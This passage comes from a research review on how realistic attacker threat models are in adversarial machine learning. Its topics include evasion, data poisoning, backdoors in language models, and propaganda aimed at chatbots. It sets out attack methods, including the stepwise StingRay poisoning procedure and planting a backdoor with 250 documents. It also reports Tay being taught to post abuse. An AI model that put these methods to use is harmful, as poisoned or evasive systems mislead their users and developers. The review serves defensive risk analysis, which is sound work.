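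Most papers fall in a query range that few participants reported. This mismatch in the table is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, as 24.1% of the projects did. Reducing the number of queries still makes an attack more widely usable, since one that needs a handful could work on up to 44.4% of the projects.

### Assumed shares and public data

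For poisoning, Grosse and colleagues took the shares of altered data assumed in research from a survey by Cinà and colleagues, which concentrates on image recognition. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered 10–30%, and in the other 12 they altered less.

They compared these figures with how much of their training data the participants took from public sources. About 30.3% took none and 20.4% took less than 10%. They estimated that fewer than 10.7% took between 10% and 30%, the range that most of the papers assumed. The estimate is rough because the questionnaire offered no option between 15% and 25%. Another 20.7% of participants didn't answer.

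An attacker who can alter half of a dataset can also alter 20% of it, so the rarity of the middle range matters less than how many projects took at least 10% of their data from public sources. Based on the other replies, that was at most 28.6%, including the people who didn't know. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks that alter less than 10% of the data, which many of the newer experiments already study.

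The share from public sources is also only a proxy for what an attacker could alter. A company that takes half of its images from the web may draw on thousands of sites, and an attacker who buys expired domains usually gets only a small fraction of those images. But the proxy can be too low, since outsiders may supply data that isn't public, such as customer uploads, spam reports or labels from a contractor. Of the participants who said that outsiders couldn't access their training data, at least 42% still took 1% or more of it from public sources.

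Missing replies affect all of these percentages, because Grosse and colleagues divided by all 271 participants. They report that 32.8% of projects let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but not access the training data or the model. Among the 203 people who answered all four questions on access, the figure is about 44%. People with sensitive systems may have been more likely to skip questions, which would bias the results in an unknown direction. The sample also leaned towards Europe and North America. The replies date from mid-2023, so they probably cover few assistants that search the web or agents that run commands, both of which give outsiders many more ways to supply input.

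The questionnaire had no question about perturbation size, but the replies suggest that budgets from image research often don't suit the participants' systems. Just over half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, far fewer than a photograph has. In the earlier linear example, the advantage of a deliberate change over a random one would shrink from 388-fold for a photograph to tenfold for an input of 100 values. More than a third of the participants also relied on domain experts, who might recognise an impossible combination of values that no limit on ε would rule out.

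Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers spread evenly around 50, and the researchers dropped the question as uninformative.

### Attacks that practitioners noticed

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning:

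- Users of a recruitment system spammed it to improve their chances of finding a job.
- Two participants reported image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, though they doubted that anyone had caused these on purpose.
- One reported, without details, that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs.
- At one company, a partner's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

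Of the other 19 replies, nine were too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing time.

These replies are not enough to estimate either budget, but the sabotaged labels show a kind of access that the web measurements don't cover. Paid labelers can flip a large share of the labels without having to get past a crawler or filter.

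Other replies show how hard it is to tell attacks from accidents. One participant had seen a common family of malware dominate the training data until a new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter, although the effect looked like poisoning. Another had watched users carry out black-box evasion by hand, trying different comments on a spam filter and telling one another which ones got through.

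A few attacks have become public, and *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists three. Attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it flagged harmless files. Others evaded face recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. The paper gives no perturbation sizes, poisoned shares or counts for any of them. A perturbation budget wouldn't describe the Tay attack, because users could write whatever they liked.

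### Phishing pages, spam and a competition

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that attackers try to fool every day. Some of the researchers worked for companies that run such systems, which gave them access to information that outsiders rarely see.

Their first case study describes how Facebook blocks spam. A classifier that examines the content of a post is the last of four layers. The earlier layers check whether a program is posting, whether the account is genuine, and whether it behaves like a normal user. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. An attack that sends thousands of slightly different images to estimate a gradient would probably look like bot activity and fail before its perturbation size mattered.

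For the second, they looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. None of the tricks on these pages requires a gradient. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20), and some pages left out the name or the logo.

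These changes far exceed the usual perturbation budgets. If an attacker removes a black logo from a white page, some pixels change by 255 brightness steps, about 32 times the common budget of 8. The attack can still work because victims don't see the original page beside the fake one, which only has to look plausible to someone in a hurry.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be sure how the attackers made these pages. Their sample also over-represents clumsy attacks, because they searched only pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-made adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would never reach an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare.

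The third case study was a competition in 2021. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. In pixels the perturbation budget was effectively zero, but contestants could rewrite the underlying code as they liked. Four teams evaded every detector with every page:

| Place | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|
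| 1st | 320 | day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | – |

The ranking rewarded teams for using few queries, which is a poor measure of effort. The winners, two experts, took all 42 days, although this somewhat overstates their effort because they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. One person working alone took third place in 12 days, and the fourth-place team probably automated most of its work. An attacker without a query limit might well prefer the attack that used 9,982 queries.

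Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included tests on a real system, and 27% did not mention cost.

### What attacks and defences cost

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that every threat model should include the costs to both attacker and defender. The defender would first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker could gain with what the attack would cost, then combine that likelihood with the possible damage to get the risk. A defence is worth building only if it costs less than the risk it removes. The attacker's costs should include working time and expertise as well as queries and computation. They quote the head of AI at Sophos,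 a security company, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common pattern, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

They also want threat models to cover every component of a system, including the steps before and after the model. Their other two positions are that companies and universities should cooperate more, and that researchers should publish their code without fear of blame for mistakes.

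Neither perturbation size (ε) nor poisoned share (α) measures the cost of an attack. A large perturbation costs an attacker almost nothing extra and may save money. The number of poisoned examples is only a rough guide to cost, because buying one expired domain may provide thousands of images, while sabotaging one label takes a bribe or an insider.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turn the defender's side into a formula. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks don't raise the robust model's error rate. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

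z = pA

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. In Bunzel's comparison, robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones. At that loss, attacks would have to make up 8% of inputs to justify the robust model.

The result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. With attacks in 1% of inputs and the same loss of 7.6 points, the robust model becomes the better choice once a successful attack does about 8.6 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. That ratio is plausible for bank fraud but less so for product recommendations. The formula leaves out the extra cost of training and overstates the benefit of robust models, which attacks can still fool. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should change the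 system around the model instead.

### Propaganda written for language models

The best-documented recent attempts to influence what language models learn or read involve Russian propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages, produces more than three million articles a year, according to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* The organisation found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for machines, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

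Leaked documents provide more direct evidence of intent. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian news report on Bloomberg's findings, describes 73 documents from Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and monthly edits to at least 100 texts, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Bloomberg also found three imitations of Wikipedia similar to one the company had proposed for Armenia. Their hosting provider later blocked them. The documents confirm a plan, but they don't show that any model learned from the pages.

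Several groups have tested what chatbots say:

- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked ten chatbots for false claims from the Pravda network. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports the results.
- The German broadcaster NDR studied the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and put 30 questions to chatbots, as told in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.
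- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about the Latvian election from four AI search assistants.
- The Global Disinformation Index commissioned a test of two models on topics that mainstream news hardly covers, for GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Answer repeated a false claim from the network | over 33% |
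| NDR | Answer cited the network | 2 of 30 |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Russian-language answer cited a hostile state's source | 34.6% |
| GDI | Answer repeated a contested or false claim from a Kremlin-aligned site | about 70% |

The percentages differ mainly because the tests counted different things. GDI's high figure comes from topics on which the models could find few other sources. NDR's result is based on only 30 questions, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 21%.

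None of these tests shows that propaganda changed a model during training. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit named specific Pravda articles as sources, which suggests that they had looked them up. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones, and attribute the gap mainly to how the assistants retrieve information. GDI also describes models searching the web and finding only the sites that cover a topic, which is when a retrieval attack needs the fewest texts.

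The propagandists write whole pages, so we can estimate only the amount of poison, and their total output sets an upper limit on it. If all 3.6 million articles that the network reportedly published in 2024 entered a training set of 10 trillion tokens, at an assumed 500 tokens each, they would make up 0.018% of it. Many are near-copies of one another, and developers usually remove duplicates, so the real share is probably much smaller. For the German project, only one page in 800 would have to enter the training set to reach 250 documents. But that threshold is for the gibberish backdoor, so we can't use it to estimate how many articles it takes to change a model's answers about a war.

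The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. It combined survey data on chatbot use, the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers affected. An error in any of these inputs would affect the estimate. The estimate concerns exposure and does not give a poisoned share or count.

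Governments can also supply a large share of the training data without planting anything. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data, which is within the 10–30% range that looked unrealistic for outsiders. The figure applies to one language with little text online, and it doesn't show that anyone wrote the articles to influence models. Still, a government that controls most publishing in a language could change what a model learns in that language through the articles it normally publishes.

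### Why few reports don't mean few attacks

In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Raff and colleagues note that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks marked no real cases, although the Tay and VirusTotal cases were already known. Part of the reason is that researchers disagree about what counts as an attack. Mink and colleagues list Tay as poisoning, while Raff and colleagues say that ordinary users who provoke a chatbot aren't carrying out an adversarial attack in the machine-learning sense.

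Attacks also go unnoticed because few people look for them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on a freelancing website. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had ever put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

The interviews suggest why. Several participants regarded security as a separate field and learned what their projects, clients and courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Responsibility was often unclear, and security teams hardly talked to machine-learning teams. Those who wanted a defence had trouble finding ready-to-use software. Only one participant, a defence contractor, had been assigned work that explicitly covered such attacks, and said "we see it all the time". A sample of 21 freelancers can't show how common these attitudes are, but it does show how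 an attack could go unrecorded.

Companies have little reason to publicise the attacks they find. If they notice one attack in 20 and report one in ten of those, five public reports would mean about 1,000 attacks. If they notice half and report half of those, five reports would mean about 20. Nobody has measured either rate, so we can't estimate the number of attacks from the number of reports alone.

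The lack of reports is more informative about attacks with obvious effects than about subtle ones. If someone ruined a bank's fraud detector by poisoning a quarter of its training data, the losses would probably start an investigation. Targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, so the model's owners might never find out.

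## Arguments over which threat models are realistic

Much of the dispute rests on argument because records of real attacks are too incomplete to show which attackers researchers should plan for. The dispute began with perturbation budgets. By mid-2018, well over fifty papers, many of them presented as security research, had studied defences against small changes to an input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attacker these defences would stop.

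### Five kinds of attacker freedom

They sort attackers by what they are free to submit to a model:

| Freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | A command hidden in an advertisement |
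| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face |

In the last three rows, the attacker can build an input from scratch. There may be no original to measure a perturbation from, so ε has no clear meaning.

In their pay-per-view example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border, as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already crop videos and film television screens. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has similar freedom, although the viewers in that case are bystanders rather than accomplices.

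In the voice-assistant example, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement, telling the assistant to buy something or unlock a door. The attacker needs to disguise the sound only if someone can hear it and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If the assistant does confirm it, the owner learns of the command anyway, so disguising the sound does little to help the attacker.

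Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to indistinguishable changes, and found none. An attack that is hard to notice may last longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't make an indistinguishable change can make a more obvious one or start from a different input.

### The case against the standard rules

Nearly all the defence papers they reviewed assumed that the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε. This assumption is closest to the indistinguishable change in the table, but ε is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change by any of the usual distance measures.

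The papers' own examples of attacks don't fit the rules either. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can use a clear spray that is meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would also defeat a human reviewer. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working and has no reason to start from a random known sample. In each case, Gilmer and colleagues ask whether someone with that goal would choose a small perturbation over every other method.

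They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 6.45% of unaltered images and the adversarially trained one misclassified 16.15%. An attacker submitting random images would therefore need about 16 attempts on average to fool the ordinary model and about six to fool the adversarially trained one.

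Robustness to small changes may not carry over to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the model.

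One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed about the test set attack, and the paper presents his view separately. He thinks the share of inputs a model gets wrong is usually the wrong measure for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error near most images in one step, so it is more dependable than luck. His objection is fair when the attacker knows the model or has a good substitute, but an attacker with neither may do better with ordinary images.

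### What small budgets are good for

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a written version of a lecture, defends norm limits while conceding that they don't describe real attacks. Researchers want to know how a model behaves on images outside the dataset, but paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. If a change is small enough, researchers can reuse the original image's label. Goodfellow therefore argues that the limit, ε, should be as large as possible without changing what the image shows. He calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes invisible.

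This also explains the choice of distance. Apart from the 1s, the closest two images of different handwritten digits in his example are a 4 and a 9, which differ by 0.76 at the pixel where they differ most. If each image can change by up to 0.3 per pixel, the two can't become identical, because 0.3 + 0.3 is less than 0.76. The ℓ2 distance works less well. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 readable but has an ℓ2 size of 4.8, while another 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another.

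The resulting game is precise, takes little compute to run and is hard for defenders to win, which makes it useful for basic research. Goodfellow hoped that a simple solution to the game would also work on images that are harder to label. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defences trained directly on the benchmark's measure and failed outside the permitted range. His argument still justifies the research, but it doesn't support the claim that a higher score makes a product safer.

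Small budgets can also serve as a minimum test. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails at 1/255 is vulnerable to every attacker with the same knowledge and at least that much freedom, even if real attackers prefer other methods. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that such a model is secure. A model that passes may still fail against larger changes, as the altered backgrounds show. Most tests also give the attacker the model's parameters, so failing one doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable to attackers without them. Making a model pass usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so a company needs some reason to expect attackers who would exploit the weakness before doing so.

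One reason to defend against computed perturbations before they appear in real attacks might be that attackers improve. They may use crude tricks today only because those still work, and turn to computed perturbations once defenders block the alternatives. The methods are improving, as the newer attacks on GPT-6 Astra showed. A defender who waits for the first real case may also have to replace a model already in use.

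However, attackers who improve won't necessarily keep to small changes. They may find better ways to crop videos or rewrite malware. To prepare for them, defenders need to test against several kinds of change, including some they didn't train on. Gilmer and colleagues recommend holding back whole families of harmless transformations for these tests.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In evasion, the defender releases a model and the attacker can adapt to it for as long as it stays in use. A poisoner has to plant documents before training starts and can't revise copies that have already been collected, so they can't adapt a page copied in 2024 to a filter written in 2026. The argument that attackers will improve is therefore weaker for old training data, unless the poisoner correctly guessed how future filters would work.

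### Probability multiplied by cost

Raff and colleagues, who circulated their argument in 2023 and published it in 2025, start from a company's budget. They define its exposure to an attack as the probability of the attack multiplied by the cost if it succeeds. Using their own judgement, they rate nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge:

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
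| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

A grey-box attacker knows some details of the system. "Solvable" means that defenders already have good tools that don't require a robust model.

They rate white-box attacks as impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could alter the medical record instead. For grey-box evasion, they cite tests under realistic conditions in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded. M-Attack-V2 has since exceeded that rate on several commercial models, which supports their rating of evasion as realistic.

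Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to eight published cases. In one, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which makes the robustness of the face recogniser much less important. In another, researchers studied an antivirus program from Cylance and found that adding certain text to malware made the program trust it. Here they recommend a robust model, because the company had to give its program to home users, and anyone could take it apart.

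In a similar calculation for ImageNet, Goodfellow finds that one defended model would be the best choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs, and that another would never be the best choice. He warns that a stronger attack could make either defence look worse. Although he defends small perturbation budgets for research, he agrees with the risk-based view that a company should also count the errors a defence causes when nobody is attacking.

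### Is poisoning unrealistic?

The rating of poisoning is the weakest part of the table. Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning at about zero because careful evaluations often find it ineffective, defenders can check their data or return to an older version, and an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to try something else.

The study cited for poisoning's poor results tested it as a protection against face recognition, which is quite different from planting a backdoor in a language model. An attacker also may not have to change much data, since 250 documents were enough, at every model size tested, to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish.

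Their main proposed check is a cryptographic signature on each example and its label, which reveals any later change. This protects data a company already holds, but doesn't help if the company signs a page that was poisoned before collection. Raff and colleagues recognise this gap, but argue that the attacker would then need either a more powerful attack that works with correct labels or a dishonest labeller. Clean-label attacks on images already work with correct labels, at least in the laboratory, and text for pretraining has no labels to check. Returning to an older version works only if someone notices the attack and knows when it began.

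The measurements of expired web addresses are also evidence against a probability of zero, because they showed that an outsider could have cheaply bought part of some large image collections. The 2025 version of the argument keeps the 2023 rating and doesn't cite these measurements.

It does add that the ratings describe the average company, and they are more defensible for such a company. Most practitioners in the 2023 survey said outsiders couldn't access their training data, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can still inherit a backdoor from its supplier.

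The arithmetic is also a problem, because a probability near zero multiplied by a large cost isn't always near zero. If an attack would lose $100 million, the expected loss is $10,000 at a probability of one in 10,000 and $1 million at 1%. Nobody has measured the probability of poisoning well enough to choose between these figures. The formula for deciding whether to build a robust model also defines the probability as the share of inputs that are attacks. Poisoning happens before the model receives any inputs, so it needs a separate estimate.

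### When robustness is worth paying for

Raff and colleagues single out some organisations that should still work on robustness: governments and their suppliers, banks and other organisations where a successful attack pays well, and companies whose models other companies build on. They advise these organisations to list their models and the attacks each one might face, then make the highest-risk models more robust, using knowledge of the specific problem where possible. They recommend reducing the remaining risk by changing the process around the model. For example, Microsoft could have had people review the data and each update before its chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users.

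For everyone else, they suggest checking a random sample of a model's predictions by hand to set a statistical upper limit on how common attacks are. If a company checks 3,000 inputs and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs. By their break-even formula, a robust version of a 95% accurate model would then be worth using only if it lost less than about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, assuming all errors are equally harmful. This method needs reviewers who can recognise an attack. It is also a poor guide for a bank, where a single fraudulent transfer could cost more than thousands of ordinary mistakes.

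### Grading an attacker's knowledge and control

Terms such as "black-box" leave out a great deal. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, grade attackers on four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the input properties used by the model the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
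- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

When they applied this FAIL model to nine earlier attacks, they found that six hadn't specified the attacker's leverage.

They also tested their own poisoning attack, StingRay, on a copy of an Android malware detector. The attacker has a malicious app and wants the detector to pass it as harmless. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose harmless apps that resemble the malicious one.
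2. Add some of the malicious app's features to them, such as the permissions it requests, but few enough that they still look harmless.
3. Discard any altered app that would noticeably damage the detector's general performance.
4. Add up to 425 of the remaining apps, about 0.5% of the training set.

The attacker can't choose the labels, which come from the antivirus tools at VirusTotal. Suciu and colleagues built over 19,000 altered apps to test the labeling, and VirusTotal labeled 89% of them harmless.

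Before using the poison, the attacker tries it on a substitute detector. The table compares success on the substitute with success on the real target:

| Limit on the attacker | Success on the substitute | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
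| Has a tenth of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Has only separately collected apps (about 44,000) | 36% | 29% |
| Can change only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Keeping the features secret protected this detector much better than keeping the algorithm secret. Hiding the features also misled the attacker, who would have expected 79% of attacks to work when only 3% did. The same poisoned share could therefore be a serious threat or a minor one, depending on what the attacker knows.

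The result doesn't carry over to every system. On CIFAR-10, the StingRay attack succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge and between 63% and 71% of the time when the attacker couldn't see part of each image. A malware detector can use private information, such as an app's reputation, but the pixels of a photograph are hard to keep secret.

The FAIL model complements the two budgets, perturbation size and poisoned share. Its leverage dimension specifies which features an attacker can change, while ε limits how much each can change. Suciu and colleagues treat the number of poisoned examples as a separate constraint.

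### Different standards for attacks and defences

One attacker is stronger than another if it can do everything the other can, and more. Any attack that works for the weaker attacker also works for the stronger one, so an attack paper proves more when it assumes little knowledge and small budgets. A defence paper proves more when it assumes a lot of knowledge and large budgets, because a defence that stops the stronger attacker also stops the weaker one.

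Gilmer and colleagues use the same logic to spot faulty tests. If a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, the test with the stronger attacker probably missed attacks that would have succeeded, because that attacker could have used any attack available to the weaker one. They count 18 defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported.

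An attacker who is allowed to poison 10% of the data may poison only 1%. Some filters find a large group of poisoned examples more easily than a small one, so a test at exactly 10% may be easier for the defender than a test at 1%. A defence paper should therefore let the attacker choose any share up to the limit. Similarly, a detector that catches large perturbations may miss small ones.

How much access an attacker should have also depends on the purpose of the attack. Full access is appropriate when researchers want to test whether a defence works, but giving the attacker the model's parameters weakens a claim that criminals could attack a bank. The white-box support-set attack from the few-shot experiments is therefore useful for testing a classifier, but it is weak evidence that outsiders could damage one.

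Defence research can also overestimate attackers, which Suciu and colleagues warn gives an inaccurate picture of the danger. A defence against an attacker who knows everything may reduce accuracy so much that nobody should use it. A worst-case test shows what a defence can withstand, but a company also needs to know which attackers are likely before it adopts the defence.

### What a paper should report

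*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to specify the attacker in a related problem, distillation attacks, in which someone copies a commercial model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers. Some defences alter the answers to make them less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. The proposal describes the attacker by a query budget (how many requests they can send), a data budget (how many different prompts they have) and an interface profile (what the service lets users send and see).

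The number of prompts and the number of requests are separate budgets. An attacker with 5,000 good prompts and 20,000 requests can ask each question four times and keep the best answer. In one defence, the altered answers often contained repeated passages. Deleting those passages made the copied model significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had suggested, without any extra requests.

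Poisoning researchers could similarly distinguish the documents an attacker tries to plant from those that reach the training data. By the earlier estimates, an attacker posting comments on web pages would need about 6,300 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data. The poisoned share doesn't measure this effort, just as ε doesn't measure the number of queries. Distinguishing bounded changes from complete replacement, as Sosnin and colleagues did in 2026, would also help readers see which results they can compare.

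Here is how two attacks from earlier sections might look in a fuller report:

| | M-Attack-V2 on images | Gibberish backdoor in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Up to 16 brightness steps | Whole documents |
| Amount altered | One image | 250 documents |
| Knowledge | Four public image encoders | No access to the model's parameters |
| Queries before the attack | None | None |
| Access needed | Get the model to read the image | Enter the training data, then put the trigger in a prompt |
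| Access tested? | Yes, on commercial models | No, researchers inserted the documents |
| Rule for success | Answer matches the target picture | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |

Apruzzese and colleagues would add the attacker's working time and expertise.

### Stealth, costs and future access

Researchers disagree about stealth partly because they use ε for two purposes. Goodfellow uses it to keep labels valid, while many security papers use it to keep attacks hidden. Gilmer and colleagues are right that an attacker rarely needs an image to match an original. Even in clean-label poisoning, the labeller sees only the altered image of a Labrador and has to recognise it as a Labrador. Someone who puts an image on a website to mislead an AI assistant can usually choose both the photograph and the change.

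But an attack may still have to look ordinary even if nobody compares it with an original. Raff and colleagues criticise a printed patch worn on a hat to avoid face recognition, because it would draw a guard's attention. An attacker can avoid suspicion with a small ε or a good disguise. Tests with people should therefore show them what a reviewer or guard would see, usually without the original beside it.

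The sides also disagree over costs, partly because different people pay them. For example, a language model might have a 1% chance of containing a harmful backdoor that would cost each of the 1,000 companies building on it $100,000. Each company's expected loss is $1,000, so none would spend $5,000 on its own tests. Their combined expected loss is $1 million, so a $200,000 inspection by the model's developer would be worthwhile if it caught most backdoors. But the developer may not pay for it if the losses fall on customers. A risk calculation that is correct for the average company can therefore leave a shared danger untreated. Conversely, a company may protect itself with a robust model that makes more ordinary mistakes, and those mistakes may harm its honest customers.

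It is harder to judge whether attackers will have the same access in the future, because access can both shrink and grow. Libon and colleagues note that many providers once showed users the probability of each token but have since restricted this. Anthropic stopped letting users write the beginning of its newer models' answers, while DeepSeek still allows it. But assistants that search the web and agents that run commands have given outsiders new ways to supply input. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security, but they don't estimate when.

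Closing off access also protects new data better than old data. If a website blocks anonymous comments today, the comments a crawler copied last year remain in the archive, and a developer can train on them years later.
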